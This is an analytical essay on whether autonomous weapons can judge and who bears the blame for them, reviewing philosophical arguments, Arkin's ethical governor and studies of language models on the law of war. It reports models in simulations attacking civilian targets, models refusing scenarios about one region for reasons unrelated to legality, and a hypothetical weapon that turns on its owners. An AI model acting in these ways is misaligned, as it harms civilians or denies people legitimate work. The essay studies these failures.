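Critics can object to a weapon whether or not it has a mind, and an army would seem to have a reason to avoid it in either case. Without a mind, the weapon cannot really judge, and it makes no sense to blame it. If it has a mind, it might be able to judge and take the blame, but it might also refuse orders, behave unpredictably, deserve punishment, or have interests of its own.

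The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow developed the part about blame in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He thought a war can be just only if someone is responsible for deaths like these. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because a truly autonomous machine can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander did not order the attack and could not have controlled it. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer. So nobody seems to be responsible. This problem is known as the *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004.

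Human Rights Watch found a similar gap in the law. Commanders are liable for a subordinate's war crime if they knew or should have known about it and did nothing to prevent it, or if they failed to punish it afterwards. A commander may have no warning of what an autonomous weapon will do, and cannot effectively punish the weapon. The programmers would be criminally liable only if they had caused the unlawful act on purpose. Victims could try to sue the manufacturer, but few people who have lost their homes in a war can bring a case in a foreign court.

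Sparrow's argument is stronger for a weapon with a mind than for one without. If a sergeant shoots prisoners against orders, we blame the sergeant more than the general, because the sergeant chose to do it. If a weapon has no mind, no one else's choice comes between the commander's decision and the deaths. Like someone who lays a minefield, the commander has released a dangerous device without knowing exactly what it will do, and we can ask whether the risk was reasonable. Sometimes it will have been, and no one will be to blame for the deaths, as can happen when a shell goes astray. Legal responsibility is harder to assign, because a careless decision may not be a war crime, but governments could change the law.

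Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that people remain responsible for whatever an AI weapon does. He distinguishes acting autonomously, or without supervision, from having autonomy, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own principles and reject them. A weapon that learns from data can act autonomously but cannot have autonomy, so he treats it as an extension of the people who built and used it. How much blame each person deserves depends on whom they had a duty to protect, what they knew or should have known, and how far they caused the harm.

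Unlike Sparrow, Bellaby thinks that even careful programmers bear a little responsibility. He places far more on senior commanders and politicians, and almost none on the soldier who presses the launch button. Sharing the blame doesn't reduce it, since several people can each be fully responsible for the same death.

Bellaby sees this as a reason not to use the weapons, because officers and politicians would have to accept punishment for decisions they did not make and could not control. But they do control whether to deploy the weapons. If they know beforehand that they will have to answer for whatever the weapons do, holding them to that is not obviously unfair. Knowing this might also make them more careful about where they send the weapons.

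Dombrovszki notes that driverless cars raise the same problem, and that philosophers respond by trying to settle who is responsible for accidents rather than demanding a ban. The comparison helps show that a gap in responsibility is not always a reason for a ban. It is less helpful for judging how serious the gap is, since a car kills only when something goes wrong, while a weapon is meant to kill.

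Purves, Jenkins and Strawser noticed that there could also be a *merit gap*, where a weapon behaves admirably but nobody deserves the praise. They found this much less worrying than having nobody to blame, and wondered whether we treat praise and blame differently or are just inconsistent about whether machines are agents.

### If the weapon had a mind

Bellaby thinks a machine with real autonomy would be too unreliable to use as a weapon. It would have to be able to question everything its makers told it, including whether people matter more than other species and whether to prefer the country that built it. It might look at both sides in a war and decide that killing its owners would do the least harm.

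No soldier has autonomy in this demanding sense, yet we hold soldiers responsible for what they do. People cannot step back from all their values at once and choose new ones, and Bellaby himself says that human reflection starts from considerations we have because we are human. If a soldier can be responsible while keeping the basic values of their upbringing, a machine might be responsible while keeping the basic values of its training. Even then, an army would need good evidence that training had made those values dependable before it armed the machine.

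The ability to refuse orders can be an advantage in a weapon. As Bellaby says, armies expect soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and Human Rights Watch objected to robots partly because they would never turn on a tyrant. A weapon that refused to shoot prisoners would be better than one that obeyed. But it might also refuse lawful orders, or act on its own view of who deserves to win.

Human Rights Watch doubted that punishing a robot by altering its software would satisfy the robot's victims, and thought the threat of punishment could influence a robot only if the robot understood it. Punishing a weapon would make more sense if it could suffer, but its suffering would then also matter when an army sent it into battle. McGinnis expected armies to use less force when only robots were at risk. This restraint would be harder to justify if the robots had an interest in surviving, because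 armies might then have reason to protect them as they protect soldiers.

A machine might raise some of these difficulties without the others. McGinnis warned against assuming that a machine with human abilities would also have human nature. People tend to put their own welfare first because evolution favoured animals that did, and a machine with a different history might not. It might understand that a man was surrendering and not care what happened to itself. Such a machine could judge the situation and would have no interests for its owners to respect, but threatening to punish it would be useless.

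Some of the difficulties arise whether or not a machine has a mind. For example, engineers cannot always predict what a trained network will do. Companies already train language models to refuse certain requests, and an army could test how reliably a weapon refused unlawful orders without first settling whether it understood them.

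## Whether judgement in war can be reduced to rules

The most obvious way for an army to make its weapons refuse unlawful orders is to write the law down as rules for them to follow. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think such rules would never be enough, however good the technology became.

### The codifiability objection

The core of their argument is short:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
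2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

To reach a conclusion about weapons, we must also assume that decisions to kill require moral judgement. *Codifiable* means that someone could write a finite set of rules that gives the right answer in every case and that anyone could follow without further judgement.

Premise 1 relies on the idea that a computer does only what its instructions specify. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say little to defend it. They spend more time on premise 2, which they take from moral philosophers, especially John McDowell. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), McDowell agreed with Aristotle that general claims about how to behave are true only for the most part. He thought that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will eventually seem wrong in some case. Even philosophers who believe in moral principles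 often agree that people need judgement to apply them. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought that almost every rule of conduct had exceptions.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a story from Paul Scharre's service in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. A machine programmed to kill enemy combatants might lawfully have shot her, but the soldiers did not. A programmer could add a rule against shooting children. But some armed groups use child soldiers, so the programmer might add an exception for children who are firing at someone. The programmer would then have to consider a child who has found a rifle and is shooting at tin cans, and McDowell would expect the list of such cases never to end.

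Still, each of these changes improves the code, and soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong people too. The story does not show that a weapon with a long list of rules would do worse than soldiers.

In one sense, judgement in war must also be codifiable. Suppose a wise officer took Block's finite list of every film a robot's camera might record and wrote down the right response to each. A robot following the list would match her judgement wherever the right answer depended only on what the camera recorded. McDowell could reply that nobody could write such a list, and that it would record her verdicts without capturing what she understood. That seems right, but it makes premise 2 a claim about which rules people can write and understand, so the premise does not directly limit what a machine can do.

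Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish moral mistakes from empirical and practical ones. A soldier who thinks a shovel is a rifle makes an empirical mistake, and one who fires too late makes a practical mistake. A soldier who makes a moral mistake can see the facts clearly and still wrongly conclude that he is permitted to shoot. They accept that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people.

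Suppose that soldiers facing a thousand decisions wrongly kill 40 people through empirical mistakes and 5 through moral ones, while a machine facing the same decisions wrongly kills 10 through empirical mistakes and 15 through moral ones. The machine has worse moral judgement but wrongly kills 20 fewer people. The codifiability objection gives no reason to prefer the soldiers here. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that combatants must also act for the right reasons, but that is a different argument, which would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

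### Dreyfus and the frame problem

Dreyfus attacked the idea behind premise 1 long before anyone applied it to weapons. This idea, which he called the *epistemological assumption*, is that we can formalise whatever people do skilfully as a set of rules, and that a computer can use those rules to do the same thing. He allowed that scientists might find laws that describe skilled behaviour, but he thought AI researchers had confused such descriptions with explanations of how people act skilfully. A physicist, for example, can write an equation for the curves a cyclist follows to stay upright, but the cyclist does not use the equation.

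He also argued that rules apply only within a context that someone has already understood. A weapon can follow the rule "do not fire near a school" only if it can tell that a building is a school, and perhaps whether refugees are living there during the holidays. Programmers could write more rules for recognising schools, but those rules would also need a context. McCarthy's point about the pocket calculator, that at some stage the machinery just carries out the logic, is only a partial answer. Machinery can apply a rule to the symbol for "school" without another rule, but something still has to attach that symbol to the right buildings.

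McCarthy himself, with Patrick Hayes, identified a related difficulty in 1969 while trying to use logic to describe the effects of actions. If a robot moves a box, its program must infer not only that the box is in a new place, but also that the walls are the same colour and the door is still open. Writing a separate statement for everything an action doesn't change is impractical. This is called the *frame problem*. Logicians have since found ways to avoid it, but philosophers now also use the name for the broader problem of how a system can determine which of its information is relevant to what it is doing.

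Dennett illustrated the broader problem with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come out too. Its designers build a second robot that considers the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is ignoring thousands of irrelevant effects.

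An aircraft that is about to attack a house has the same problem. It may have access to today's date, which hardly ever matters to an attack but matters a great deal if a ceasefire begins today or the family next door is holding a wedding. The designers can't program the aircraft to ignore dates, and they can't program it to work out everything that might follow from each one. People usually notice the facts that matter without knowing how they do it. That makes the ability hard to program, but it does not mean a machine could never have it.

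### Why written law is hard to program

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024), by a philosopher at the US Military Academy, argues that following the law of war is much harder than it looks. The law might seem easier to program than morality because lawyers have written much of it down.

One difficulty is that rules vary so much. A computer command specifies exactly when it applies and what to do. Some laws are almost that specific, while others are very abstract, and laws include permissions as well as prohibitions. Rules also get their authority in different ways. Schieman recalls that even as a child he could distinguish his parents' orders about the dishwasher from the rules of a game he had chosen to play. A programmer would have to spell out such differences, which people find obvious.

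The meanings of words also shift. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Communities differ in what they think reasonable, and a high standard forbids many attacks that a low one would allow. Schieman had a similar problem when he told his son not to hit people. He supposed he meant something like "never hit anyone who isn't hurting you", but found it hard to list all the circumstances that justify hitting someone.

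Schieman's third difficulty is that applying one rule may require knowing many others, and almost anything else. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". In a 1956 manual, the US Army interpreted this as a ban on assassination and on offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", which nobody could have worked out from the wording alone.

Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. In some campaigns against insurgents, soldiers have been allowed to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because insurgents also used such vehicles to recover weapons. Deciding whether this permission is a fair compromise requires knowing why the emblem exists and how the insurgents fight.

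Schieman argues that engineers who promise a law-abiding weapon are promising a great deal. He does not claim that machines can never overcome these difficulties, since people manage to.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known attempt to turn the law of war into a program. As Schieman explains, Arkin argued in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, that soldiers often break the law out of anger, fear or frustration, so a robot could improve on them without being perfect.

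Arkin proposed a piece of software called an *ethical governor*, which would stand between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It starts from the assumption that the robot may not fire, and works roughly as follows:

1. **Prohibitions.** Check the proposed attack against every prohibition taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break one, hold fire.
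2. **Obligations.** Check whether the robot's orders oblige it to attack this target. If they do not, hold fire.
3. **Collateral damage.** Compare the available weapons and firing positions. Look for a combination that is likely enough to destroy the target and keeps the expected harm to civilians as low as possible.
4. **Permission.** Fire only if the remaining harm is acceptable given the military importance of the target.

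In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor treats cemeteries as protected, so the drone holds its fire at the first step, regardless of how important the fighters are.

The advantage of this order is that the governor rejects an attack on a hospital before adding up benefits and harms. A robot that only added them up might bomb the hospital if the benefit was large enough. But the governor depends entirely on other parts of the system to recognise the hospital and to supply a figure for the target's importance. Schieman's difficulties therefore arise before the governor runs, when someone translates the law into prohibitions, and again at the last step.

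### An enemy leader in a city

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* gives an example that challenges this last step. An autonomous aircraft correctly identifies an enemy leader in a city and must decide whether firing would be lawful. Cars come and go, and a school bus might arrive. The aircraft also has to weigh the leader's death against the civilian deaths, and his importance may change as the war goes on.

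All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the aircraft carries a bomb and a small missile, and its orders require at least a 75% chance of killing the leader.

| Option | Chance of killing the leader | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 95% | 12 |
| Missile | 80% | 2 |
| Missile, after a school bus stops outside | 80% | 8 |

The governor picks the missile because it is accurate enough and kills fewer civilians. Then a bus carrying 30 children stops next to the house. If each child has a 20% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths rises by 30 × 0.2 = 6, from 2 to 8.

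If the aircraft can detect the bus and estimate how many people are on it, the extra arithmetic is trivial. A computer might even respond to the changing scene better than an officer. Devitt suggests that a weapon in flight could abort if a child walked into the target building too late for the person who launched it to react.

Whether eight deaths are excessive depends on how much killing the leader is worth. Let *V* be the largest number of civilian deaths that would be justified if the attack were certain to kill him. The missile has only an 80% chance of killing him, so on this simple model the attack is acceptable if the expected deaths are no more than 0.8*V*. Before the bus arrives, this requires *V* to be at least 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. Afterwards it requires *V* to be at least 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10. Anyone who approves the second attack therefore has to think the leader's death worth at least ten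 civilian lives, but a commander cannot use this calculation to determine whether it is.

An army could set a limit of, say, five expected civilian deaths for a leader of this rank. The governor would then fire before the bus arrived but not after. But the limit amounts to setting *V* at 6.25, and someone had to choose it. It may also be wrong for this particular leader. Five seems too low if he is about to order a massacre, and even one death may be too many if he has already lost his command or is due to sign a peace agreement in the morning. An engineer could add a rule for each of these cases, but McDowell thought that process would never end.

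The governor would also have to evaluate waiting. Suppose there is an even chance that the leader will still be in the house after the bus has gone. Waiting then offers a 40% chance of killing him, with one expected civilian death. The net value is 0.8*V* − 8 for firing now and 0.4*V* − 1 for waiting, so firing now is better only if *V* is more than 17.5. If *V* is 12, firing now passes the proportionality test but waiting is clearly better, so a governor that evaluated only firing now would miss the better option.

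The example shows that deciding whether harm is "excessive" requires a judgement that the other numbers do not determine. If an officer sets *V* for each attack, the governor can do the rest, but the officer has made the judgement. If the machine must set *V* itself, it needs some way to do so other than following the rule against excessive harm. The example does not show that a human commander would do better. The law does not give the commander a value for *V* either, and relies on what a reasonable commander would decide.

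### Law that is good enough

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016) says he thinks people overestimate what the law demands. On the *rote* conception, law is a set of clear rules to be applied literally. On the *deliberation* conception, it is a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules mean and when they apply. Machines seem better suited to rote application, but MacIntosh thinks they could also manage deliberation.

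MacIntosh imagines a machine that replaces a judge. It picks one party's interpretation of the law at random and searches past cases for statements that support it. If it finds them, it presents them as an argument for its verdict. Otherwise, it tries another interpretation. MacIntosh says we might find the verdicts plausible if we did not know the machine chose interpretations at random. He argues that several interpretations are often defensible, and that "good enough is all that law ever is".

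This may be tolerable in a contract dispute. In the school bus case, the children's lives could depend on a coin toss whenever lawyers could defend either answer. MacIntosh could reply that their lives already depend on which officer is on duty. But an officer who thinks hard about the children and decides to wait has at least given their lives some weight, which a coin toss does not do. The machine would also have produced its reasons after choosing its answer, so those reasons would not explain why it fired.

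MacIntosh also suggests that our conceptions of law and morality should perhaps evolve as we try to reproduce them in machines. Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, instead wants a law of war that no algorithm could replace because it values the judgement of people in a particular situation. Which of them is right depends on what we want from the law. Crude rules that everyone follows may be better than subtle ones if the aim is to make armies predictable, but they are not if the aim is for somebody to think about each group of people before killing them.

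MacIntosh also admits that obeying the law is not always enough. Someone who fully understands the law knows that it is sometimes right to break it, and there may be no further law specifying when. The story of the goat-herding girl raises a similar problem, because the law allowed the soldiers to spare her but may not have required it.

### Systems that learn from examples

MacIntosh pointed out that a robot might learn to copy people's moral reactions even if nobody could write down an algorithm for them. The instructions engineers write to train a neural network contain nothing about children or schools. MacIntosh's point is a serious problem for premise 1 of the codifiability objection.

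A supporter of the premise could reply that the trained network is still a finite list of numbers and operations, so it is a code of a sort. But this makes premise 2 much harder to defend. McDowell gave reasons to doubt that people could write a complete moral code in terms they understand. He did not show that a calculation with billions of weights could never match a good judge's decisions. So if "codifiable" means that people can write the rules down, learned systems are a counterexample to premise 1, unless they cannot judge for some other reason. If it means that some computation gives the right answers, premise 2 needs a new argument.

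The objection therefore does not prove Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's claim that no future machine could exercise moral judgement. But some of the difficulties that made rules seem inadequate remain when a machine learns from examples.

Schieman considers a machine that has learned from many lawful military actions and has no explicit representation of the law. At best, it would learn something close to the rule that attacking civilians on purpose is *always* illegal, but never the rule itself. If nobody in the training data ever attacks a civilian, the data fit a rule with no exceptions no better than a rule with an exception for some situation they do not include. The engineers may discover which rule the machine has learned only when that situation arises, because inspecting a trained network often does not reveal why it gives the answers it does.

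These claims are about reliability, which engineers can improve. They could constrain a learned system with Arkin's prohibitions, so that it could never fire at anyone it had classified as a civilian. This would help with absolute rules if the classification was right. It would not help much with proportionality, because there is no simple check for whether harm is excessive.

Schieman's machine is also unlike a large language model, whose training data include the Geneva Conventions and much legal commentary. A language model can quote the rule against attacking civilians and explain that it has no exceptions, but the model's recommendations may not always follow that rule.

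Ten years ago, many experts thought such systems were a long way off. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, ranked tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Skills such as keeping an aircraft level involve the least, followed by rule-based tasks such as working through a checklist after a fire warning. Tasks that require knowledge, such as Captain Sullenberger's decision to land on the Hudson River after both engines failed in 2009, involve more, and expert judgement involves the most. Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, thought computers could do well at the lower levels but that knowledge and expertise were beyond them for the time being. One well-known system of the period, which had to sort images into about 22,000 categories, was right only 15.8% of the time.

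MacIntosh had expected almost the reverse. He thought it would be easier to build a machine general than a machine soldier, because a soldier has to recognise things in the real world and a general can work from reports. Language models have since become good at drafting plans and analysing legal questions, which would have been near the top of Cummings's ranking. The marines with their cardboard boxes showed how badly a machine could do at simply detecting people. The ranking is a useful record of what was difficult for computers in 2017, but uncertainty alone has not been a good guide to what they would learn to do next.

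### How AI models do in tests

In *WARBENCH*, probably the most relevant test so far, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine AI models what to do. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites, and military targets next to protected buildings. Three experts in military law turned the relevant legal principles into checklists, and three AI models used the checklists to grade the answers.

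| Model | Recommendations that complied with the law | Relevant legal limits that the model identified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 25.4% |

The last two are small models of the kind that might fit on a weapon. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop, where they took about half a minute to reach a decision, far longer than the five seconds the researchers allowed for an urgent one. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B made it faster but cut its compliance from 31% to 7.5%. The models that did well on the law ran in data centres, so a drone that lost its radio link could not use them.

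Models that identified more of the legal limits also complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model failed to notice a limit, not because it noticed the limit and ignored it. This resembles the broader frame problem, since the hard part was seeing which facts mattered. But the best models noticed about nine in ten of the limits, so the problem has not stopped their progress.

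The quality of the models' tactical decisions also depended on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 in open country but 0.80 in cities, and 0.93 in wars between states but 0.75 in conflicts that mixed regular and irregular methods. Li and colleagues suggest that the training data covered conventional wars more heavily. That would fit Schieman's worry about unfamiliar situations, although cities and irregular wars are harder for people too.

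Some of the refusals are a clearer sign that the models had learned to refuse for the wrong reasons. Where a war takes place has no bearing on whether it is right to give legal advice about it, but the three commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused any of the scenarios set in the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent.

However, the compliance scores are weak evidence about judgement. The experts had turned proportionality into a checklist so that the AI graders would not have to judge it. A model can therefore score well by matching the checklist, but the codifiability objection is about what such a checklist leaves out. All three graders were also among the nine models tested. The 92% score is also hard to interpret without knowing how experienced officers would score.

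Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, avoided some of these problems by counting actions that are plainly wrong. Drinkall thought that military planning rarely has a single right answer, but that some answers are clearly unacceptable. In each simulated crisis, one AI model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Five of the listed actions were attacks on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

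Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. Gemini-2.5 attacked at least one civilian target in about a sixth of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA-3.1 in two-thirds. LLaMA-3.1 made an average of 3.47 such attacks per simulation, out of a possible 252 actions. The models also became more tolerant of harm as a crisis went on. In attacks on civilian or dual-use targets, such as railway stations, the average expected number of civilian deaths rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

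These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But their failures had little to do with the limits of rules, because the list described the hospital as civilian and the models did not have to recognise or weigh up anything. Arkin's governor would have blocked the attack at its first step.

Results in human rights law, a related area, are less encouraging than the best scores in Li and colleagues' test. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on realistic scenarios annotated by human rights lawyers and other professionals. The models had to work through the steps of a legal analysis, including applying the rules to the facts and proposing remedies. Their overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577 out of 1, and scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.025 to 0.774. The two tests are scored differently, so we cannot compare these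 figures directly with the 92%, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that does well on one legal test will do well on another.

Researchers still lack good tests of contextual judgement. One way to build them would be with pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact. For example, the arrival of a school bus should often change a model's answer, but the colour of the bus never should. Experienced officers could take the same test. Where they disagreed, graders could check whether the model noticed that the case was difficult instead of marking its answer right or wrong.

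## Recognising what other people intend and feel

The models in Drinkall's simulations had a list showing which targets were civilian. A soldier on a street where the fighters wear no uniform has no such list and may have to judge by how people behave. The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello argued in *Robotic Warfare* (2012) that a robot without emotions would be very bad at this.

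### The mother and the toy guns

Guarini and Bello thought that when fighters wear no uniforms, telling them from civilians requires working out what people intend. Emotions are a guide to intentions, since a man who runs towards a checkpoint in terror probably wants something different from one who runs towards it in a rage. People recognise emotions partly by drawing on their own, which a robot without emotions cannot do.

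Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* adapts an earlier example in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier could identify with her fear and the children's game and realise that they meant no harm, but a fully autonomous weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

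In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller replies that the law depends on intentions much less than this suggests. Soldiers in uniform are lawful targets whatever they are thinking. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, for example by shooting or by carrying ammunition to the front line, and under the ICRC's guidance this depends on the purpose of the act, not on the person's state of mind. Nobody may shoot the children if their guns are obviously toys, even if they wish the soldier dead, so the weapon would only have to recognise that the guns are toys.

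If the children's toy guns look real, the mother's words may show that they are toys. A machine that heard her shout "put your toys down" could translate it, which a foreign soldier might not be able to do. But Heller concedes that if she shouts nothing so clear, a human soldier would be better at understanding why she is afraid and seeing that the children are playing.

This concession may cover more cases than it seems to, because the purpose of an act is often no easier to see than a state of mind. A man carrying a crate towards the front line may be bringing ammunition or bread, and an observer who cannot see into the crate has to guess based on where he came from, who greets him and whether he seems nervous. His feelings are not part of the legal test, but they may still be evidence of what he is doing.

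### Two accounts of mind-reading

Psychologists call the attribution of mental states to others *mind-reading*. According to the *simulation* account, we do it by using our own minds as a model. To predict what the mother will do, the soldier imagines that his own children are in danger and notices what he feels like doing. According to the other account, often called the *theory theory*, we use general knowledge about people, much as a mechanic uses general knowledge about engines to infer a fault from a noise. The soldier knows that parents run towards children in danger and shout at them, and recognises the pattern. Many researchers think that people do both.

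A robot without emotions cannot use its own fear to simulate the mother's. To conclude that it cannot recognise her fear, we must also assume that simulation is the only reliable method. Human Rights Watch did not claim this. It called understanding a person's emotional state "one way" to determine intention, then said that only a soldier with emotions could understand that state. It relied on a narrower claim by Guarini and Bello. As Heller quotes them, a system without emotion could not predict what others will feel or do "based on its own states", which leaves open whether it could do so in another way.

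Some evidence about people suggests that a machine could recognise an emotion without feeling it. A patient known as SM, whose amygdala (a part of the brain involved in fear) was destroyed by disease, feels hardly any fear and was very poor at recognising it in photographs of faces. In 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that she was not looking at the eyes. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear as well as other people did, though the instruction presumably did not make her any more afraid. Her earlier difficulty is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the theory that people recognise emotions by simulating them in themselves.

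Other evidence suggests that lacking a feeling can make it harder to recognise in others. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. They judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did, but underestimated it in videos of injuries in which the victim showed no reaction. They seemed to have trouble judging pain from the situation alone. A weapon might similarly have trouble recognising a mother's fear if it could not see her face, unless it had learned from people's experience what frightens parents.

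The simulation account also causes difficulties for the human side of the comparison. Heller cites research by Daniel Ames, who found that people project their own attitudes onto those they consider similar, but rely on stereotypes about those they consider different. Since a stereotype is a theory, and often a bad one, a soldier in a foreign village may already be relying on theory just when Guarini and Bello would want him to use simulation.

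Simulation does not always require feeling anything, either. A chess player can predict an opponent's move by asking what she would play from the other side of the board. Engineers could similarly give a weapon's planning software the mother's position and the aim of keeping two children from being shot, and the software would probably produce a plan to run towards them. Guarini and Bello allowed for something like this by making an exception for a system with a "proto-emotional functional counterpart of emotion", meaning a state that serves some of the functions of an emotion, whether or not the system feels it. Human Rights Watch omitted those words when it quoted their sentence.

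### What AI can infer about people

Researchers often test the ability to work out what others think with stories about false beliefs. Someone puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, somebody else moves it, and the person being tested must say where the first person will look. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on such stories and several other tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at following false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did badly at recognising when a speaker had offended somebody by accident, mainly because its answers left open what the speaker knew. It did much better when the researchers asked which answer was more likely.

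AI models also do well on written tests about emotions, which describe a situation and ask what someone probably feels or how best to respond. Katja Schlegel and colleagues reported in 2025 that six language models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that only a being with emotions can work out what others feel, at least from a written description.

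Some known failures matter more for weapons than average scores do. In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed a familiar story in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". He made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person looking at it would believe it held chocolate. Although GPT-3.5 is long out of date, the mistake is still a useful warning, because the model gave the familiar story's answer to a story that only resembled it.

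In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues found that language models were better at inferring people's mental states than at using them to predict behaviour. In one of their stories, a shopper takes a closed can of crisps to the till, not knowing that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o was right more than 95% of the time about what the people in such stories knew, but only about half the time about what they would do next, such as whether the shopper would pay. A later model, o1-preview, did considerably better. A weapon would need the second ability, because it would have to predict what the running woman is about to do.

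Video was harder for the models of that period. In *MMToM-QA*, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues (2024) gave people and models videos and descriptions of someone searching a simulated home, and asked which of two statements about the person's goals or beliefs was more likely. People were right 93% of the time. GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, was right about 44% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers also built a program that worked backwards from actions to the goals that would explain them, and it reached about 77%. That program is a fairly pure form of the theory theory, and it has no emotions to draw on. Models have improved so much since 2024 that GPT-4V's low score is weak evidence about the best ones now, but the result shows that success with written stories need not carry over to video.

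Facial expressions are an unreliable sign of what people feel. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software that detects scowls perfectly would therefore miss most angry people. Training it on photographs that people have labelled "angry" would not solve this, because the labels record how the faces look to other people.

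### From the test to the street

All of these tests differ greatly from watching a street through a drone's camera. The writer of a test story has already picked out the details that matter, and the question directs the model to what it should think about. On the street, the weapon would have to detect, without being prompted, that the shape behind the two small shapes is chasing them. It might have a few seconds, no sound, and a view from above that shows no faces. Some of the people below might also be trying to deceive it, unlike the shopper in the mouldy crisps story.

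A human operator watching the same video also lacks most of these clues. Heller says drone operators lack the behavioural cues that mind-reading depends on, and that a bombardier or an artillery crew never sees the people it kills. In 2021 an American drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The operators had seen people moving unexpectedly in the compound, but they expected an attack from a car of that make and model and discounted evidence that did not fit. Guarini and Bello's argument is more relevant to an armed robot at a checkpoint, since a soldier in its place could see the mother's face and hear her voice.

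Even when a detector is highly accurate, most of its reports can be wrong if few people are armed. Heller mentions a commercial system that recognises certain types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Suppose that a detector detects 95% of real guns and wrongly reports a gun for 5% of unarmed people, and that 10 of the 1,000 people in a market are armed. On average, it will correctly report 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 armed people and wrongly report 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 unarmed people, so about five in six of its reports will be wrong. A soldier with the same error rates would do no better, but an army that tested the detector on equal numbers of armed and unarmed people would greatly overestimate how reliable its reports would be in the market.

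### Soldiers under fear and fatigue

In *Weapons, War and Ethics*, Wilks (2019) cited Dresden and Hiroshima against the claim that humans are well ahead of machines at telling combatants from non-combatants. The bombings show what people are willing to do, but they are poor evidence of how well people can tell the two groups apart, because the crews did not mistake the inhabitants for soldiers.

Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. To make the point, he changes the story of the toy guns so that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and has recently seen a close friend killed. Fighting is going on all around him, and the children are fifteen. The boys will die unless he sees that the mother is afraid rather than angry, realises that they are playing,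 concludes that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lowers his gun before he fires in self-defence.

Several of the studies he cites measured mistakes of this kind:

- Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had police officers decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. Anxiety almost doubled the officers' wrong responses, to nearly 20%.
- Kevin Fleming and colleagues showed American military cadets a face and then, briefly, a man holding a gun or a tool. The cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing.
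- Jessica Witt and James Brockmole found that students were more likely to think that a man in a picture was holding a gun if they were holding one themselves.
- In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.

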